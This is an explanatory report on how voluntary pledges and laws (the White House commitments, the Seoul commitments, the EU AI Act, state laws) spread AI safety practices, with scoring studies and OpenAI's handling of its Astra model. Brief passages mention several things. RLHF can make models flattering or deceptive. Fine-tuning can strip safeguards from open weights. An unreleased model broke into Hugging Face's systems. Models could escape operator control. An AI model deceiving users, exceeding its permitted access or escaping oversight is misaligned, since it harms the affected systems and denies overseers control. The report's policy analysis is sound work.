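# Regulation and voluntary commitments as drivers of the adoption of AI alignment and safety techniques

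## What are the safety practices at issue, and how can a rule spread them?

Since 2023, governments in Europe, America and Asia have tried to get the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), to test those models, document them and guard against their misuse. Governments began with voluntary pledges, but the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since required many of the same practices by law.

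An alignment technique is a method for making a model behave as its developers and users intend, and the best-known one is training on human feedback. The rules mostly address a wider class of safety practices, which includes testing, documentation, security and incident reporting as well as alignment techniques. A company can adopt many of these practices without changing how its model behaves, so their spread does not necessarily mean that models are better aligned.

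### How developers build and release a model

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that governments initiated at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, divides AI development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other data. In the second stage, pre-training, they run the data through a neural network, a web of simple processing units whose connections each have a numerical strength, called a weight. When the network makes mistakes, the training procedure adjusts the weights to improve its performance. After weeks or months of training on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the developers have a base model with broad knowledge but no settled way of using it.

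The third stage, post-training, shapes how the model responds. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training then rewards the kind of answer they rated highly and penalises the kind they rated low. A known weakness of this method is that human approval is an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and a model pushed too hard towards approval can become flattering or deceptive. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they devise attacks on their own model and train it to resist them. They can also remove dangerous material, such as some virology papers, from the training data before pre-training starts.

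In the last three stages, developers turn the model into a product. They join it to other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful questions or answers. Then they release it, and afterwards they monitor how people use it and issue updates.

### Where the safety practices come in

Most testing happens before release. Capability tests measure whether a model has dangerous knowledge or skills, such as the ability to help someone carry out a cyberattack. In red-teaming, a group of people deliberately tries to make the model misbehave in order to find faults before others do. Red-teaming is less uniform than capability testing because the group adapts its methods to each model. Red-teamers often look for "jailbreaks", inputs that get around the model's refusals.

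Safeguards are measures that prevent or limit harmful behaviour or misuse. They include refusals trained into the model's weights, as well as output filters and monitors for signs of malicious use, which operate around the model. Developers combine several safeguards because any single one sometimes fails.

The weights need protection of their own, because anyone who holds them can run the model without its developer's filters and can also retrain it. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in models whose weights are free to download, fewer than 100 training examples were enough to reverse techniques meant to suppress harmful knowledge. A thief could retrain stolen weights in the same way. The first American pledges, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), therefore committed companies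 to restricting access to unreleased weights to staff whose jobs require it and to running a programme to detect insider threats.

Other safety practices involve documentation. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its abilities, tests and known risks. An incident report records a case in which the development or use of an AI system has caused harm. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a risk threshold is reached. The framework usually centers on a conditional promise, such as to add stronger security and real-time monitoring if tests find that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon.

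Of these practices, human-feedback training, adversarial training, data filtering and output filters change the behaviour of the model or of the product around it. Red-teaming, capability tests, system cards and incident reports examine or describe that behaviour. Securing the weights keeps the model under its developer's control but does not change or examine its behaviour.

Examining a model often leads its developer to make changes. For example, a developer can use the faults that a red team finds for adversarial training. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each applied stronger safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create biological weapons. But the tests led to safer products only because the companies acted on them. A developer that ran the same tests and published the results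 would have carried out the same procedure even if it changed nothing.

### Four kinds of rule

The practices that spread through an industry depend partly on what the rule requires. The standard way of sorting rules comes from *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), which classifies them by the stage of a firm's work in which they intervene. Management-based rules intervene in planning, technology-based rules in the actions that follow, and performance-based rules in the outputs of those actions, which affect society. For AI, it helps to count disclosure as a fourth kind.

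A rule can require a specific technique. For example, EU law has required AI-generated content to carry machine-readable marks since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Such a rule spreads a practice quickly, and inspectors can check that companies follow it. But it also ties companies to the regulator's chosen method, even if that method has weaknesses. People can often remove or forge machine-readable marks, for instance. Similarly, a ban on racial variables in a model's data would not end discrimination if the model could pick up the same pattern from postcodes (Coglianese and Crum, *Leashes, not guardrails*, 2025).

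Alternatively, the regulator can require a result and leave the method to the company. Coglianese and Crum give the example of an AI-assisted braking system, which could reasonably have to pass the same test as any other car brake. This works for a product with one job. It suits general-purpose models badly, because people use them for an enormous range of tasks and many of the outputs that matter are hard to define or hard for an outsider to monitor. The EU's ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material comes close to a result rule for one well-defined harm. It takes effect in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

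Disclosure rules require companies to report information. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, for instance, a developer must publish a new frontier model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them by the day it deploys the model. Coglianese and Lazer did not treat disclosure as a separate type of regulation. They regarded disclosure meant to inform the public as a goal that a regulator might pursue by any of the other means, and disclosure meant to make managers pay attention to risks as an elementary form of management-based regulation. This section treats disclosure separately because a company that truthfully reports a weak safeguard has complied, so the duty improves the safeguard only if somebody (a manager, a customer, a journalist) reacts to the report.

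The remaining kind, management-based regulation, requires a company to write its own plan for controlling risks and follow it, without prescribing a technology or a result. Food safety is the classic case. Since the 1990s, American meat and poultry plants have had to list the hazards at each stage of processing and identify the points where they can control them. The plant sets its own limit for each point, monitors it, corrects any breach and keeps records. The government inspects the plan and the records.

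Illinois will apply the same idea to AI from 2028, when large developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Each developer defines the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, so two companies could set quite different thresholds and both obey the law.

Coglianese and Lazer argued that this approach works best where firms differ greatly from one another and regulators have trouble monitoring outputs. Coglianese and Crum think AI fits that description almost perfectly. They also point out that toxic air pollution fell in states that required prevention plans, and that foodborne illness fell after the food safety rules came in, though they add that success is never guaranteed. These precedents carry over to AI only in part. Officials can count cases of food poisoning before and after a rule, but the Illinois law is about catastrophes, which it defines as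 single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. If such events are as rare as we hope, the regulator can't judge the law by counting them and will have to look mainly at the plans.

A voluntary pledge can take any of these forms but carries no legal penalty. The White House commitments of 2023 combined them. Companies promised a technique (watermarks or similar marks on synthetic images and sound), disclosure (public reports on new models) and many internal management measures. They said they intended to keep these promises until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force.

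### The instruments in order of date

The seven companies in the first White House round were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (ANSI, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust*, 2023). The second round added eight more, including IBM, Nvidia and Cohere (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Later pledges at an international summit in Seoul drew signers from more countries, including Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu.ai of China. These signers also promised not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit*).

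| Date | Instrument | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House commitments, first round | Voluntary; 7 companies |
| 12 September 2023 | White House commitments, second round | Voluntary; 8 more companies |
| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Voluntary; 16 companies at first |
| 10 July 2025 | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary means of complying with a binding law, the AI Act |
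| January 2026 | California's SB 53 comes into force | State law |
| 2 August 2026 | EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin | Binding |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | State law |
| 1 January 2027 | Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act takes effect | State law; framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, could not enforce the duties until August 2026. For models that were already on the market when the duties took effect, it cannot enforce them until August 2027, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

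Each binding rule applies in full only to some AI companies. The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "models with systemic risk", its class of the most capable general-purpose models. The state laws define "frontier models" by the amount of computation used to train them. Illinois sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and reserves most of its duties for developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

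A state law can still spread a practice well beyond the state. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) argues that the three American laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models everywhere. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork, and notes that Illinois goes significantly further than the other two by requiring a yearly independent audit. The two readings are partly compatible, because a company subject to several similar laws has good reason to adopt one set of procedures that meets the strictest of them.

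### Adoption and improvement

Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies that had published safety frameworks by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year. They also found that it was often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm.

Such numbers could reflect two different developments. One is technical progress, in which techniques become better at producing safe behaviour or detecting unsafe behaviour, an improvement researchers can measure on models. The other is procedural convergence, in which companies adopt the same documents, tests and processes, whether or not these make models safer. The central question is whether adoption driven by compliance shows that alignment techniques have improved, or only that companies follow similar procedures.

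Wider use of a safety technique plausibly tends to lead to better versions of it. Companies that must all run a test have a reason to pay for improvements to it, and published results let them learn from one another's failures. The White House commitments were written with this in mind, and signers promised to advance the science of red-teaming as well as to do it. But a law may require little that companies weren't already doing. The Illinois act lets a developer meet its transparency duty with a system card, a document the leading companies were publishing years before the act existed.

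A practice can spread to every developer without improving, and red-teaming is a good example. Bengio and colleagues point out that a red team's findings depend on its members, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and whether the model has access to tools. They add that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low, since faults frequently escape detection, particularly when the team has little time or limited access to the model. Every developer could hire a red team before each release, give it a few days and report the outcome in a system card. Adoption would then be complete, but it would not show whether the red teams of 2026 catch a larger share of a model's faults than those of 2023 did.

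## What did companies promise the White House in 2023, and did they do it?

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In September the White House added Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. All accepted essentially the same eight commitments, which the government grouped under safety, security and trust. Some commit the companies to actions that an outsider could check, but others are so general that it is hard to see how a company could break them.

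### The eight commitments

In the first commitment, companies promised to red-team every major new model, using both their own staff and independent experts. The White House listed five matters that deserve "significant attention": help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons; hacking; the effects of connecting the model to other systems and tools; the model's ability to copy itself; and social harms such as bias. A company would fulfil the promise by having both groups test the model, covering all five matters and publishing its procedures. But the White House did not say how many testers to hire, how long they should work, or what findings would require a company to delay a release.

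In their second commitment, companies promised to "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The only definite action they promised was to set up or join a forum that develops common standards. A company that has joined one has arguably kept this promise, because the White House said only that the forum "can facilitate" sharing information about risks.

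The third commitment protects the weights of unreleased models. Companies promised to restrict access to the weights, look for insider threats, and store the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". These steps are fairly concrete, but the insider-threat programme only has to match the protection that a company gives its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that guards its secrets carelessly could guard its weights just as carelessly and still comply.

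The fourth promise is the easiest to check. Companies agreed to reward outsiders who report weaknesses in their AI systems, either by creating a bounty, contest or prize, or by adding those systems to an existing bug bounty program, which pays people who report security flaws. The White House set no minimum reward and no deadline for fixing reported weaknesses.

The fifth promise requires a company to mark the synthetic images and sound that its systems produce, using a watermark or provenance data (a record of where a file came from). The mark should identify the service or model but need not identify the user. It must also be "robust", but the White House did not define the word. The company must offer a tool that tells people whether a file came from its system. The promise does not cover text, or content that people can easily tell from reality. More importantly, it applies only to systems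 that a company introduces after it has developed its watermark, and it sets no deadline for developing one.

In the sixth commitment, companies promised to publish a report with each significant new model. In practice, this report is a system card. It should cover the safety tests the company ran, the model's significant limitations, its effects on social risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies may leave out findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. The commitment does not specify how much companies must write about each topic.

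The seventh commitment is the vaguest. Companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with misuse of a product), advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. Any large software company could point to something it does in each of these areas.

In the eighth commitment, companies promised to support the use of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer, to help train students and workers, and to help citizens understand the technology. This is not a safety practice, and companies could fulfill much of it through ordinary philanthropy.

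None of the eight commitments requires a particular alignment technique. The red-teaming commitment comes closest, with a promise to advance research on how models reach their decisions and how to make models harder to misuse.

### Scope and enforcement

Under a clause at the top of the text, commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's examples of that frontier included OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. The promise to red-team and report on models therefore did not apply to any product then on the market.

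It is unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date of each later release. If it meant July 2023, the commitments would eventually cover almost every serious model. If it meant the release date, they would cover only models more powerful than all their rivals, so a company releasing the second most powerful model would not have to red-team it.

When the eight new companies signed, the White House changed the clause to cover any model more powerful than the signer's own most advanced one (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). This made more sense for companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, which were unlikely to build a model more powerful than GPT-4 and might otherwise never have had to produce a report. Under either version, a company could release a cheaper model weaker than its best one without testing it.

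Nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept their word, and there was no penalty if they didn't. Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement that some commitments called for outside oversight but didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The main legal risk was indirect. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public, so a company that misstated what it was doing might in principle have faced a deception case. Such a case would be much easier to make about a missing bug bounty than about a failure to "advance privacy".

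The White House called the commitments only a first step towards binding obligations. Paul Scharre, director of studies at the Washington think tank CNAS, agreed in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that they were a valuable first step and said that binding regulation had to follow.

### How researchers scored the companies

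There was no official monitoring, so outsiders have had to work out what the companies did. The most thorough attempt is the study by Wang and colleagues, which covers the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They looked only at what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as internal red-teaming and an insider-threat programme, each taken from the wording of the original text. For each indicator, a company gets 1 point if its public documents show that it did what was promised, and 0 if the documents are insufficient or the researchers found none. Its score is the percentage of the 30 indicators that it meets.

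Wang and colleagues collected blog posts, technical reports, system cards and policies by hand, then used an AI search tool to look for evidence they had missed. Two team members separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. That rate is not very high for a yes-or-no question, since two people answering at random would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to ambiguous wording in the commitments and uneven detail in the companies' documents.

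The scoring criteria were often stricter than the promises. To get the point for internal red-teaming, a company had to show that its testers covered misuse, social risks and national security. Adobe had described red-teaming its image generator, Firefly, but Wang and colleagues gave the company no point in their preprint because it was unclear which risks the testers had looked at.

OpenAI scored highest. The researchers judged it mainly on o1, its leading model at the end of 2024. It got all three points for red-teaming because it had documented its internal tests, set up a network of outside experts and covered every risk area on the White House's list. It got two of the three points for weight security. It had described a secure research environment for its models and a system that controls which employees can access the weights, but the researchers found no evidence of an insider-threat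 programme.

It missed four other indicators:

- The o1 system card discussed a number of safety problems but did not give a comprehensive account of the model's limitations.
- OpenAI's usage policies listed forbidden uses but not appropriate ones.
- It had formed a Safety and Security Committee, but the researchers found no relevant mention of a trust and safety team.
- Together with Microsoft it had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but the fund's stated aim was to improve understanding of what AI can do, and not of its nature, limitations and impact.

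That leaves 25 of 30 points, or 83.3%. Some of the misses are debatable, such as when a company publishes a long system card but leaves the section on limitations incomplete.

### The results

The average company scored 53.3% according to the results section of the published paper, 54% according to its abstract, and 52% according to both the preprint and the abstract on the Wang and colleagues publication page. These differences are too small to affect any conclusion.

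The table compares OpenAI's points with the average for all 16 companies. The averages for individual commitments come from the preprint, and the overall average comes from the published paper.

| Commitment | OpenAI | Average of 16 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 of 4 | 50% |
| Weight security | 2 of 3 | 17% |
| Rewards for outside reports | 2 of 2 | 34% |
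| Watermarking and provenance | 4 of 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 5 of 7 | 64% |
| Research on social risks | 3 of 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | 35% |
| **All indicators** | **25 of 30 (83.3%)** | **53.3%** |

Anthropic had the second-highest score, 80.0%, after OpenAI, followed by Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Amazon and Meta both scored 66.7%. Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other companies.

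The July 2023 signers averaged 69.0% and the September signers 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect the difference arose because the commitments fitted the first group's business better. Several of the September signers do little model development of their own. These scores don't show that the pledges changed any company's behaviour, since the leading companies may already have been doing much of what they promised.

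According to the preprint, seven companies could show an internal red-teaming programme and eight an external one. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had covered all the risk areas that the White House listed. Six companies got no points. The average score of 35% is surprisingly low, since red-teaming was the first commitment on the list and probably the best known, but strict criteria like the one Adobe failed partly explain it.

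The companies scored worst on weight security. Eleven scored zero and none got all three points. Only Anthropic reported an insider-threat programme. The published paper gives the average score as 17% in its abstract but 22.9% in its results, probably because of how Palantir was scored. In the preprint, Palantir gets all three points by default in the detailed notes, because it is not known to develop frontier models, but zero in the summary table. The companies have 11 of the 48 available points (22.9%) if those three are counted and eight (16.7%) if they are not. Only the lower figure fits the count of 11 companies at zero.

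The 92% average for watermarking includes eight of the 16 companies that did not develop models that produce images or sound, which the researchers gave full marks by default. Excluding those indicators for those companies lowers the overall average from 53% to 50%. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged about 84% on watermarking, higher than the average for any other commitment. Many of them followed Content Credentials, an industry standard for recording where a file came from. Having a ready-made standard may have made this commitment easier to keep than the others.

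Information sharing was uneven. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. But only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models directly. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to give the Commerce Department early versions of their models to test before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

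The average score of 34% for rewarding outside reports is probably too low. The White House let companies either create a new bounty or extend an existing one, but the researchers made each option a separate indicator, so five companies that did one of the two scored only 50%. On a literal reading, those five kept the commitment, which brings the total to eight of the 16 companies.

### Disclosure and conduct

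The study measures what companies published, but a company can take precautions without telling anyone. Only the commitment on public reporting included a general promise to publish. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some companies may therefore have kept promises without getting points for them.

The researchers still think that public documents are a fair basis for scoring. The companies made their pledges in public and have spoken in favour of transparency. Each company also controls its own score, because it decides what to publish. The researchers agree that fully describing a company's security defences could weaken them. But at least one company had published enough to meet each of the weight-security indicators, so they argue that others could disclose more without much risk.

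This is a good argument for more disclosure, but a score of zero doesn't always mean that a company broke its promise. How strongly it suggests that depends on the commitment. For public reporting, companies promised to disclose information, so the average score of 64% measures fairly directly how far they did what they said. Bounties are similar, because a reward that nobody has heard of can't attract reports. Salesforce, for example, claimed credit for its bug bounty but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems, so a researcher who found a fault in one of them would have had the same difficulty as Wang and colleagues in telling whether the fault qualified.

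Weight security is different because even a careful company might stay silent about it. Nvidia sells related security services to its clients, but it got no points because it did not clearly say that it protected its own models in the same way. It probably did. The 17% is therefore strong evidence that the public could not tell how well companies guarded their weights, but only weak evidence that they guarded them badly.

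The scores can also overstate what companies did. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. And since all the evidence came from the companies, a company could get a point for red-teaming by describing a suitable exercise, even if the exercise was poor at finding faults.

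An earlier investigation reached similar conclusions by a different method. Wang and colleagues recount that the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signers in 2024 what they had done about each commitment, for an article in *MIT Technology Review*. All but Inflection replied. Heikkilä found evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing, outside reporting and public reports. Asking the companies directly helps a little with the problem of disclosure, because they could mention work they hadn't published, but Heikkilä also had to rely largely on their own accounts.

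The leading developers could document most of what they had promised, but many of the other signers could document less than half. Because it was difficult to establish more than that, Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges specify what evidence would count as fulfilment, ask different things of companies with different businesses, and require a public report on what each company did, perhaps six months after signing. They also wanted these reports to cover whether a company had changed anything because of the pledge.

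### What became of the commitments

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which briefly made parts of the pledges mandatory. Developers of the largest models, defined mainly as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, had to report their training plans, the security of their weights and their red-teaming results to the government. The reports went to the Commerce Department, so the order did not give the public a way to check whether companies had kept their 2023 promises.

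President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Wang and colleagues point out that this did not undo the commitments, because the companies had made them separately. The companies meant to keep them until comparable regulation arrived, and no such federal regulation has followed. The White House never specified whether a state or foreign law would count. A company could therefore argue that the EU's AI Act or California's law has already released it from its commitments.

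Trump's administration at first showed little interest in testing models before release, but it has since set up voluntary arrangements of its own. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). An earlier version would have allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had still not published it in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could not read it and debate its meaning as they could with the 2023 commitments.

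The closest successor to the commitments is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Five of them had signed in 2023, while Amazon and Microsoft, two of the original seven, are not among the signers. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

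1. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

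Unlike the 2023 commitments, the accord names alignment, and most of it concerns checking safeguards rather than the safeguards themselves. An outside auditor could fill part of the gap that Wang and colleagues found, because an auditor can examine things like weight security that a company has good reason not to publish.

But the accord is as voluntary as the 2023 commitments. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that it refers only vaguely to possible future laws, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it just "a start". The auditors report to a committee of each company's own board. Unless the companies publish the auditors' reports, researchers scoring the 2026 accord would face the same problem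 that Wang and colleagues faced with the 2023 commitments.

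## What do companies' published safety frameworks commit them to?

In 2023, companies promised the White House to red-team their new models, but did not settle what they should do if the red team found something alarming. Pledges made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 addressed this gap. The signers promised to decide in advance how much risk was too much, explain the decision in a public safety framework, and hold back any model they could not make safe enough.

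### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The 16 original signers were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai.

In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, each company undertook to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. Each also agreed to explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of situations that would cross them, and define them clearly enough that someone could assess whether a model had crossed them. The company would monitor how close its models were to the thresholds and describe the safeguards it would use. "In the extreme", if no safeguards could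 keep the risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

This promise is stronger than anything in the White House commitments. But each company sets its own thresholds, and a company that set them high enough would never have to stop. The signers agreed to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, but gave nobody a veto.

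The signers also repeated most of the White House promises, including red-teaming and marking synthetic images. They promised to report publicly on what they did, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree that outweighed the benefit to society. They could change their approach as the science developed if they publicly explained the changes and the reasons for them. Their frameworks were due by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

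### Who published one

Four more companies signed after the summit, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Twelve of the 20 signers have published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

Six of the companies have not published a safety framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM summarised its existing governance practices but did not publish a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published one for AI that runs on its devices. The number of companies with published frameworks was still 12 in September 2026, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies revise their frameworks.

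Zhu's list of publication dates suggests that the deadline mattered. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul announcement, though Google DeepMind's came only four days earlier. Naver and Magic followed in the summer of 2024. The other seven published in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, though xAI released only a draft then and its final version in August.

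A company could publish a framework and still fall short of the pledge. The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' policies, concluded shortly after the deadline that most of the 16 original signers had failed to keep at least one part of their pledge. Those it named included Meta and xAI, which had published something, and Mistral, which had not.

### How a framework works: OpenAI and Astra

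OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a useful example because the company had to apply the April 2025 version to a dangerous model in 2026.

OpenAI first chooses which risks to track. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irreversible. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The categories it tracks include biological risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

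OpenAI calls its thresholds High and Critical. Roughly, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Words like "many" leave much to judgement. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is more exact. A model crosses it if AI development speeds up so much that, for several months, an advance as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3 takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024.

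OpenAI then tests the model and compiles the results into a report. In early August 2026, OpenAI said that its tests of a forthcoming model, Astra, could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). After further tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra was its first model to cross the Critical threshold (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

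The threshold a model reaches determines when it needs safeguards. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the model's risks. For a Critical model, it must also minimize those risks during development, even if it plans no release. In August it therefore slowed work on Astra, expanded testing, and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. It released the model on 3 September with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), and planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers at first.

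The framework seems to have affected what OpenAI did, but it is harder to tell whether OpenAI did everything it had promised. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI described its security measures in detail for High models but not for Critical ones, so nobody could compare Astra's protections with a list written in advance. They also quote a commitment to "halt further development" at Critical thresholds. In August OpenAI slowed development instead of halting it, which was consistent with that commitment only if a model that *might* be Critical did not yet count as Critical.

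Finally, OpenAI's framework sets out who decides. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends safeguards. Senior management makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk, and can act without the group. A board committee can ask for information, and the board can reverse the decision, but no one outside the company has a vote.

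OpenAI was already replacing these rules while it applied them. In August, after another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company said it was rewriting the framework (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). In late September it was working on rules for "safety cases", which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce such arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it admits AI developers can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

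### How the twelve frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI compared all 12 frameworks with how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. They used 65 weighted criteria, grouped into four dimensions that count equally: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them (with safeguards and security, for example), and governance (who makes the decisions and who checks them). Scores on each criterion could range from 0%, if the company did not mention the matter, to 100%. A promise that a company "will" do something earned a higher score than a statement that it "may consider" it.

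Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42 came third with 24%, although SaferAI had helped to write its framework. Cohere came last with 8%. The "best of all" column in the table shows the score a company would get if it copied the strongest provision from the 12 frameworks for each criterion.

| Dimension | Median | Highest company | Best of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
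| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **Anthropic, 34%** | **54%** |

Governance has the largest gap between the median company's score and the score a company would get by combining the best provisions from all the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is a problem of adoption, since banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors that AI companies could imitate. In risk analysis, even the best provisions combined score only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet invented good ways to measure these risks. If these explanations are right, companies could raise their governance scores a lot by copying one another's procedures, but would need technical progress to do much better on risk analysis.

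Some of the weakest scores concern the risks that alignment techniques are supposed to reduce. The median score for measures against loss of control, in which a model escapes its operators' authority, was 6%. Anthropic promised to develop "an affirmative case" for safety but gave no road map, Google DeepMind stated that it was researching approaches, and OpenAI described how it wanted models to behave. None committed to a particular alignment technique or a measured level of performance. This may be reasonable, because researchers don't yet know what will work, but it lets a company comply with its framework without solving the problem.

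Nine companies scored zero on looking for previously unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored at most 10%. None set a numerical standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum share of jailbreaks that may succeed. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. xAI specified a scale of harm, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, but no company stated the probability it would tolerate for a harm of a given severity. Without that probability, it's hard to know what xAI's figures rule out, since almost any powerful technology has some chance of contributing to 100 deaths.

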